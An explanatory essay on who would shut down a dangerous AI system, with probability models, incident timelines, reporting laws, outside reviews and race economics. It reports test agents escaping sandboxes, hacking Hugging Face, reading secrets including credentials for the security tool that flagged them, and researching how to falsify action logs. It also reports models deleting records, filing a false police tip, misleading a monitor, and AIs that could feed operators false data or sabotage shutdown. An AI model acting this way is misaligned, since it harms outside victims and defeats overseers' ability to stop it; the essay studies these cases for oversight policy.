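# Who would shut down a dangerous AI system: the company that runs it, its board, the government or activists

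## What shutting down an AI system requires

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it from operating, temporarily or permanently. The systems that worry people most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a handful of companies build and run on large banks of servers. Such a system counts as dangerous if keeping it running carries a serious risk of harm to people outside the company, whether because someone misuses it, it malfunctions, or it does things nobody asked for. The company's managers, its board, a government agency or a court might then stop it, or activists might push one of them to act.

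A lot of people now care about the answer. After a run of incidents in summer 2026, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

A common answer is that the company would shut the system down, because it has the means to do so. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall (2026) in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting off a system locally is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Companies have also published conditions for halting deployment, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among the shared features of a dozen developers' safety frameworks (their policies on which risks require which safeguards). Jonas Schuett, who has written about how developers could pause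 together, gives a commercial reason to stop in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*: a model with dangerous capabilities may be "just not a good product". But he doesn't want to rely on that and expects governments will need to enforce pauses at some point.

Others say outsiders should be able to shut down a system because they do not profit from it. A company earns money from its model, while much of the harm falls on other people and the company does not pay for it. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the strictest position. It says that companies should get no veto, and that if Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company he runs, he might well be replaced by someone more interested in the money. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*,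 wants governments to have emergency stops of their own. Two members of the US Congress, Lieu and Moran, also have a bill that would give the federal government "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Lieu's office. The idea predates the current alarm, as Fortune (2023) reported AI researcher Stuart Russell's suggestion that a system that breaks the rules should be taken off the market immediately and its developer fined 10% of annual revenue.

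Another possible answer is that nobody would shut the system down, or nobody would in time. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* made this case just after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and then took him back. It argued that whoever has the power to shut a system down will not want to use it, will put off the decision, and may find at the last minute that a shutdown is complicated. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database and found no stop of any kind in 972 of them, about 80%. A database of harms will miss many cases where somebody quietly stopped a system early, so the true share of systems that get stopped is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

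These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the company can be the party most able to stop its system and also the one least inclined to. Vermeer, who considers the switch trivial, also told Hall that the incentives to use it are "just not aligned".

### Degrees of shutdown

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) points out that there is no single plug to pull, because strong AI systems run across many computers. It also quotes President Trump as saying of dangerous AI systems that we "always have something to stop them". Shutdown comes in at least five degrees, and someone who would readily do the mildest might never do the most drastic.

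The mildest form of shutdown is halting one run, such as a conversation, task or test, which causes little disruption and is easy to undo. The software company MuleSoft sells a tool that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) or, in an emergency, a whole company account. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. It introduced this requirement after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

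The next step is to withdraw a feature, a version of the model or some users' access while the rest of the product keeps running. The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the office of Congressman Lieu, would require developers to keep the technical ability to take several measures of this kind, including suspending accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk. They would also have to be able to stop inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. The bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026.

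Most people take shutting down an AI system to mean withdrawing a model worldwide. Microsoft did this in 2016 with its chatbot Tay, 16 hours after release, when users had got it to post offensive messages. Anthropic did it in June 2026 with its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US government order. Withdrawing a model can be more complicated than it sounds. Microsoft accidentally turned Tay back on about a week after turning it off. Second Thoughts listed what an OpenAI engineer would have had to turn off in 2023 to stop GPT-4: the ChatGPT product, several interfaces through which other companies' software used the model, the copies that Microsoft ran for its own customers, and any experimental services the two firms were running internally, perhaps without a complete list of them.

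All of this leaves in place the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Deleting the weights goes further, and is the only step meant to be permanent for the model itself, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has done it. Perez notes that when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built from its users' faces, the proof of compliance was the company's own sworn statement. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes verifying that a dangerous model is completely gone as prohibitively difficult.

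Finally, the company could close. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that a leading developer should do this and announce that its product is too dangerous to build, mainly as a signal to governments and rivals. The author believes this would be legal for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests), but concedes that one closure probably would not bring about regulation. One commenter replied, plausibly, that OpenAI and Anthropic would not be preparing to sell shares to the public if they thought shutting down was the right course. Closing a company would not necessarily delete its weights, since a creditor or buyer might want them.

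A wider shutdown harms more people who did nothing wrong. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about technical interventions, noting that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre. It advises looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. A company might therefore stop a single run but not shut down a flagship product.

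### Who could act

Managers at the developer, the company that builds a model, decide from day to day what runs, and the company's board can overrule or replace them. A deployer, an organisation that puts the system to use, can stop using a model it bought. Cloud companies and data centre operators can cut off a system's servers or network connection, even if they did not build the system. Government agencies can order a company to stop, within their legal powers. Courts can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, if somebody sues. Activists cannot shut down a system or order anyone else to, so they try to influence the people who can.

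Perez's incidents give a rough idea of who has stopped AI systems so far. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies, 58 were orders from agencies or the executive, 41 came from courts, 34 from infrastructure providers such as platforms and cloud companies, and 32 from automatic cut-offs inside the system. The count has no separate category for activists, so if a campaign embarrassed a company into withdrawing a product, the stop was counted as the company's.

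### Four conditions

To shut down a dangerous AI system, an actor must know of the danger, be willing to act, have the authority to act, and be able to carry out the shutdown.

A person can easily meet some of the requirements for shutting down a system without meeting the others. ControlAI imagines an engineer who notices a serious problem in another company's system and is willing to act, but may still need days to reach someone with the power to stop it. Perez describes a real case in which the danger was obvious and anyone present had the right and the means to end it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days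 later.

Perez has his own four-part scheme, which covers what can technically be stopped, who has authority, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. That scheme suits someone drafting a law. Predicting what people will do requires treating willingness as a separate factor, because someone can have the evidence, the authority and the means to stop a system and still prefer to wait.

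The chance that an actor shuts a system down is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(shutdown) = P(knows) × P(willing, given that it knows) × P(has authority, given both) × P(able, given all three)

The conditions matter because the failures are connected. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) warns that a capable AI system could feed its operators false monitoring data, talk them out of acting and compromise the shutdown mechanism at the same time. Multiplying four separate averages would not account for this. The product also can't be larger than its smallest factor, so an actor that is hopeless at one of the four has almost no chance of shutting the system down, however good it is at the other three.

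Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a company's model has started doing something dangerous and the public has not heard about it. The company has a 0.9 chance of finding out, a 0.3 chance of being willing to stop a product that earns money, full authority to stop it (1) and a 0.9 chance of succeeding if it tries. The government has only a 0.3 chance of finding out. It is more likely than the company to be willing (0.6), but it has a 0.7 chance of having the legal power to act and, because it has to work through other people's equipment, a 0.8 chance of succeeding. If the danger then becomes public, both will know about it (1).

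| Invented numbers | Knows | Willing | Has authority | Able | Chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, danger still secret | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Government, danger still secret | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Company, danger public | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Government, danger public | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.34 |

Publicity changes only who knows, but it reverses the ranking. The government's figure more than triples, while the company's hardly rises because the company mostly knew already.

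A small change in willingness would undo this reversal. The example holds willingness fixed, but a public scandal would probably make the company more willing to act. If its willingness rose from 0.3 to 0.4, its chance would be 0.36 and it would be ahead again. The government may also be unwilling to act. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that when AI executives and researchers asked for outside restraint on the race to build stronger models, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "We can't pause."

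Activists have almost no authority, so multiplying their numbers together gives a result close to zero, whatever the other numbers are. But they can raise everyone else's result. In this example, a group that publishes the evidence raises the government's figure from 0.10 to 0.34, and one that organises a boycott can try to raise the company's 0.3.

If the decisions in the last two rows were independent, the chance that at least one of them shuts the system down would be about 0.52, which is less than the sum of the two rows. The chance that neither does would be about 0.48. In practice, the decisions are not independent. Each side may wait for the other, making a shutdown less likely, or a threat from one may prompt the other to act, making it more likely.

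Real cases hint at which condition tends to fail. Of the 972 incidents in Perez's data where no stop occurred, 340 had a way to stop that nobody used. In 506, the technical means existed but the legal authority did not, and in 126 the technology was missing. I'd put limited weight on the figure of 506.

Two language models did the first round of coding, and their codes for whether a stop was feasible matched only about 60% of the time. Perez also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, though a reader could reasonably call many of them technical. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, where the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in 5 when a stop was possible but missing. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about the systems that frontier developers now run.

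### Three meanings of "more likely"

Even with perfect numbers, "who is more likely to shut it down?" would be three questions.

Asking who would shut down a dangerous AI system can mean asking who would act first. The company has an advantage there, since it usually sees the problem early and needs no permission. Companies account for more of Perez's stops than any other actor, but for less than a third of the total.

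The question can also mean who would stop the system before it does serious harm. All four conditions must then be met before the harm occurs. Counting past stops does little to answer this question, because some came only after people had died. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. "Nobody in time" is a much stronger answer to this question than to the first, because small delays that each look reasonable can add up until it is too late.

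The question can also mean who would act if the company objected. The company would then not shut the system down by choice, however good its engineers are. A government, a court, an infrastructure provider, or the board (if only the managers objected) would have to compel the company or bypass it. The *If Anyone Builds It* website addresses this case when it dismisses any plan that fails if Altman refuses. Even under compulsion, however, the company usually carries out the shutdown itself. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the June 2026 order but withdrew its models anyway, with its own staff and on its own systems. Colgan and colleagues find that if a company had refused, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully have cut the electricity quickly.

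## Who learns of the danger first

The developer usually gets the first evidence that its system is dangerous, because the system runs on its computers and leaves records there. But months can pass before anyone at the company understands that evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both had held signs of trouble for weeks or months. In OpenAI's case, the victim learned of the attack before OpenAI did.

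### What each actor can see

A developer can record everything a model reads, writes and does, often including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The developer also has test results, alarms from security software, and other AI models that read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. But there are too many transcripts for people to read. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of them for break-ins by its Claude models, a first automated pass still left 9.2 million for Claude to review. As a result, a company mostly finds the problems it has thought to search for.

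Managers and directors see only what their staff report to them. A deployer sees how the model behaves in its own business. A cloud company sees how much computing power a customer uses, but usually not what the customer's model is doing with it.

Regulators mostly see what developers send them, although a few governments also run their own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI saw this danger first because it was running the test and held the logs, but regulators are rarely in that position.

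Outsiders see the damage but may not know whose system caused it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own security system detected the July intrusion, and the company reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. The company worked out that a system of autonomous AI agents was behind the intrusion, but not which model drove them or who ran it. By 16 July, law enforcement had a report of a dangerous AI system but no known operator to ask to stop it.

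Outsiders can also find problems by examining a released model, and a report from Amazon about Fable 5 preceded the US order of June 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

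| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Kept running agents in the same research environment |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
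| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | The service was running again | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories | Nothing, because it did not know |
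| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

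The internal team saw the forbidden internet access around 26 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days after that date. OpenAI had relevant evidence throughout. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having both missed warnings and failed to act on them. These failures differ because someone who fails to act on a warning may know of the danger and be unwilling to stop, while someone who misses it doesn't know.

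The advice of 27 June could be either, but I think the staff mostly failed to recognise what they were seeing. They were watching a test in which agents were supposed to hack things, so signs of hacking would have looked fairly normal. When the damage became unmistakable on 5 July, responders took the service offline the same day. Even then, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

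I doubt that one decision on 27 June would have prevented everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July, so halting a single run in June would have helped only if it had led someone to look harder before starting more. Restarting the tests on 7 July looks like the worse decision. OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, but it had not understood how the agents were cooperating, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

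During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security tool that had sent the alert.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the claim concerns catching an incident whose details the company already knew. A page also only prompts someone to look. The June alert did that too, and the person who looked let the run continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute pause rule is meant to address this problem.

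All this suggests breaking up the first of the four conditions for a shutdown. For a company that records everything its model does:

P(knows) = P(someone notices the evidence) × P(they recognise the danger, given that they notice) × P(word reaches someone who can stop the system, given both)

Multiplying invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 gives the company a 0.28 chance of knowing in the sense that matters, compared with 0.9 in the earlier worked example. Using 0.28 in that example, with the other numbers unchanged, cuts the company's chance of shutting down a secretly dangerous system from 0.24 to about 0.08. The company's head start is therefore a smaller advantage than its access to the logs suggests. This does not put the government ahead, because a government's chance of knowing would have to be recalculated in the same way.

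This case is limited as evidence because it was an internal test and the main model involved was a prototype. No customers were using the model, and the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products were off. Customers might have noticed a problem in a product sooner. But a company loses far less by stopping a test than by withdrawing a product, and OpenAI still took weeks.

The other reason is that most of the timeline rests on OpenAI's word. The company had no obvious motive to invent warnings it missed, which makes its account more believable. It also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were working for OpenAI. For a more independent look at the agents' behaviour, it brought in reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the research group Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report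 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The reviewers' own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a slightly wider window starting on 26 June, though almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Both windows exclude the May sighting, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

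### Anthropic's incidents

Public disclosure by one developer can prompt another to check its own records. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests and stopped running them the same day. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April.

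The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to show METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases, a testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake, although the model had been told in its instructions that it had no access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to stop it.

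Anthropic found the transcripts but later changed its mind about what they meant. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Since September it has thought that the models read the evidence in a biased way that favoured carrying on, and were reckless about harm. Its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The explanation matters for shutdown because a company that blames an operational failure will fix that failure and keep the model running, while misalignment calls for a different response.

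Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the extra monitoring the company has since added, including a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. In Anthropic's own trials, the new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A separate set of monitors, which read the chain of thought afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to accept this and find no real harm. Monitors that rely on a model's own account of its actions can evidently repeat the model's mistakes.

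A smaller incident was also slow to surface. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays that Anthropic had not noticed the tip for more than two months. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

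The police had the tip from the first day, but they marked it as spam and had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it. Like Hugging Face, they had only part of the evidence, and the developer had the rest. Anthropic described this and other unplanned actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

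Companies can also overlook a missing safeguard, because a filter that is off flags nothing, and its empty log can look the same as one from a period with no dangerous requests. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run in one internal pipeline from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that this lapse got less attention than other parts of the risk report that disclosed it.

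All of these disclosures came from Anthropic, which chose to look for misbehavior in its models and publish what it found. They don't show that its models misbehave more than those of a developer that has published less.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

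The law defines an incident narrowly. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

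On a plain reading, the false tip falls outside all of this, and so probably do Anthropic's four break-ins. The Hugging Face intrusion is less clear. Nobody was hurt, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions, and a lawyer could argue that this counts as deceiving the developer. An opposing lawyer could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer.

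In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that signatories should meet for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule fits the 2026 incidents much better than anything in SB 53. But the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so it is unclear how far the duty extends to a prototype that no customer could use.

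California's reporting deadline runs from discovery of the incident, and the European code's from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July and went public the next day, well within any of the general deadlines. Such a reporting duty would therefore not have shortened the preceding 54 days, when the company had evidence but had not understood it. The same goes for the police tip. Cutting the deadline from fifteen days to one would not help either, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

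The reports also go to officials, and neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could have relied on either scheme to find out that they were victims. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, from which activists and journalists will learn little.

US officials mostly investigated the Hugging Face intrusion after it was public. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. These inquiries can help establish who was at fault, but they came a month too late to stop the intrusion.

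### Whistleblowers

An employee who recognises a danger can report it even if their manager is unwilling to. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who make such reports. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The protection applies to disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with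 the power to deal with the problem, but not to disclosures to a newspaper.

European law is broader in one respect. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. But the directive is designed for reports of breaches of law, so a report of something dangerous but legal may not qualify.

I expect whistleblowing to work best where staff understand a danger and their bosses refuse to act. The OpenAI case does not look like that. The evidence suggests that few people there realised the forbidden internet access seen in May was the start of something serious, and legal protection for whistleblowers does not help when staff don't recognise the danger.

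### Outside testers

An outside tester can bring expertise that the company lacks and has less reason to ignore a danger. METR has done the most outside testing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

How much a tester learns depends on what the company allows. For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting testers in the future. They say this affected judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings.

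METR gave its most direct verdict on a developer's risk claims on 20 October. Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment very low in February and low in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company had left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

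So the outsiders could agree with the conclusion without being able to confirm the reasoning behind it, which is an awkward basis for a shutdown. If a company's methods might miss a rise in risk, a reviewer who relies on the company's write-up might miss it too. More access would help, and Anthropic has started to provide it. Five days before the review, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company also argued that it can't publish everything, because some of the evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

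The first results appeared on 5 November. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, because a developer whose models improve themselves quickly could lose track of what they can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outside reviewers are there to catch this kind of problem, and METR needed non-public data to assess it. The public can't check the reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster.

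Interpreting the evidence may be a deeper problem than getting access to it. Cotra (2026), one of the three researchers who spent those days inside OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If she is right, a regulator could have every transcript and still not know which ones to worry about.

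## When a company gains or loses by stopping its own system

A company that knows its system is dangerous still has to decide whether stopping it is worth the cost. A firm that cared only about profit would use a simple rule:

stop if p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the system causes serious harm if it keeps running, L is the part of the harm the firm would pay for, and C is what the firm loses by stopping.

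Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The firm would pay at most $10 billion of that, and stopping the model would cost it $500 million. The firm's expected loss from carrying on is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so it carries on. Society's expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so society would be better off if the firm stopped. The firm would stop only if the chance of harm rose above 5%, but society would benefit from a stop at any chance above 0.5%.

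Treating the cost of stopping as the same for the company and society is a simplification. Customers would lose a useful product, but some of the company's lost sales would go to rivals, which is not a loss to society. In this example, stopping is right for society as long as the total cost is below $1 billion.

The $10 billion limit matters because a firm can't pay more than it has. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that such a limit may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. They also expect many victims to be people who never bought the product and so can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

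### Liability, reputation and insurance

Each of these can change the firm's choice, though insurance can make stopping either more or less likely. The table uses the same 1% chance of harm and $500 million cost of stopping.

| Change to the example | Firm's expected loss | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None: the firm pays at most $10 billion | $100 million | Carries on |
| Courts make it pay $60 billion, and it has the money | $600 million | Stops |
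| It pays $10 billion and also loses $45 billion of future business | $550 million | Stops |
| As above, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone traces the harm to the firm | $275 million | Carries on |
| An insurer covers the $10 billion for a premium the firm has already paid | $0 | Carries on |
| The law requires insurance for the full $100 billion, at a price that matches the risk | $1 billion (the premium) | Stops |

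Reputation may be the strongest of these incentives for a leading developer. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could lose far more in future business than in damages. But this incentive works only if people know whose system caused the harm, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken into its servers.

An advantage of compulsory insurance is that the firm pays for the risk before anyone gets hurt. But the insurer would need a good estimate of that risk, and Askell and colleagues point out that a harm could be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

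*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that liability could help prevent even a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. A company deciding whether to release a misaligned system can't tell in advance whether it will cause a survivable accident or the end of humanity, because the same failure could cause either. Fear of paying for the accident could therefore deter the release that would have caused the catastrophe. This works only if the company thinks a survivable accident is reasonably likely.

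Real companies also contain people who don't want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues consider pure profit-seeking an implausible worst case, and warn that treating companies as if they only seek profit can be self-fulfilling. The rule still helps show how much those other motives would have to outweigh. In the original example, managers would have to be willing to give up $400 million more than their firm's interest justifies.

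### How competition weakens restraint

The cost of stopping depends on whether rivals also stop. Suppose $420 million of the $500 million cost is business that customers would take to other companies. If every company had to stop at the same time, the company's cost would fall to $80 million. That is less than its $100 million expected loss, so it would choose to stop, even though its liability has not changed.

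Askell and colleagues describe how competition can also reduce safety over time. One company spends less on safety to move faster, which improves its chance of being first. The others then cut their spending to keep up. All of them may end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. The argument assumes that being first is valuable, which they admit may be false, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Not every race ends this way. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but regulation and liability make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

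*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

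Staying in the race can be rational for a company because, as Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it had stayed in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company values winning at +100 points and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it drops out, its rivals carry on and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so its expected score is −200. If it stays in, the chance of catastrophe rises to 21%, but it has a one in four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its expected score is about −190. It therefore stays in, although it would much prefer that nobody raced, which would give it a score of zero.

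*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule could make. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers racing each other take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan chose the racing figures from an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts, and the 4% is uncertain for the same reason.

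Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to competition for first place and the rest to harm that each developer doesn't count, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, competition's share is 44%. Better liability rules alone would therefore leave much of the problem in place. When just one developer slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

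There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices followed their position in the race, not the level of risk or their personal attitude to risk. Playing a game is very different from serving on a company's board, but the result fits the worry that a company in second place will be the least willing to stop.

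All this work is about how fast companies develop AI, and withdrawing a finished model is a slightly different decision. A company can put a withdrawn model back on sale, so it may lose little of its lead if the withdrawal is short. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is in the racer's interest, arguing that people overestimate what the winner would gain and that racing makes opponents race too.

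### Voluntary withdrawals

A company may still have a commercial reason to stop a dangerous system, because a visibly harmful product is bad for business. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. The comparison works best when customers can see the danger and are at risk from it. It applies less well to a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital, since that model may still work well for everyone who pays for it.

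Companies have certainly withdrawn AI systems quickly. The costs below are rough judgements from what each company switched off.

| Case | Speed | Cost to the company | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
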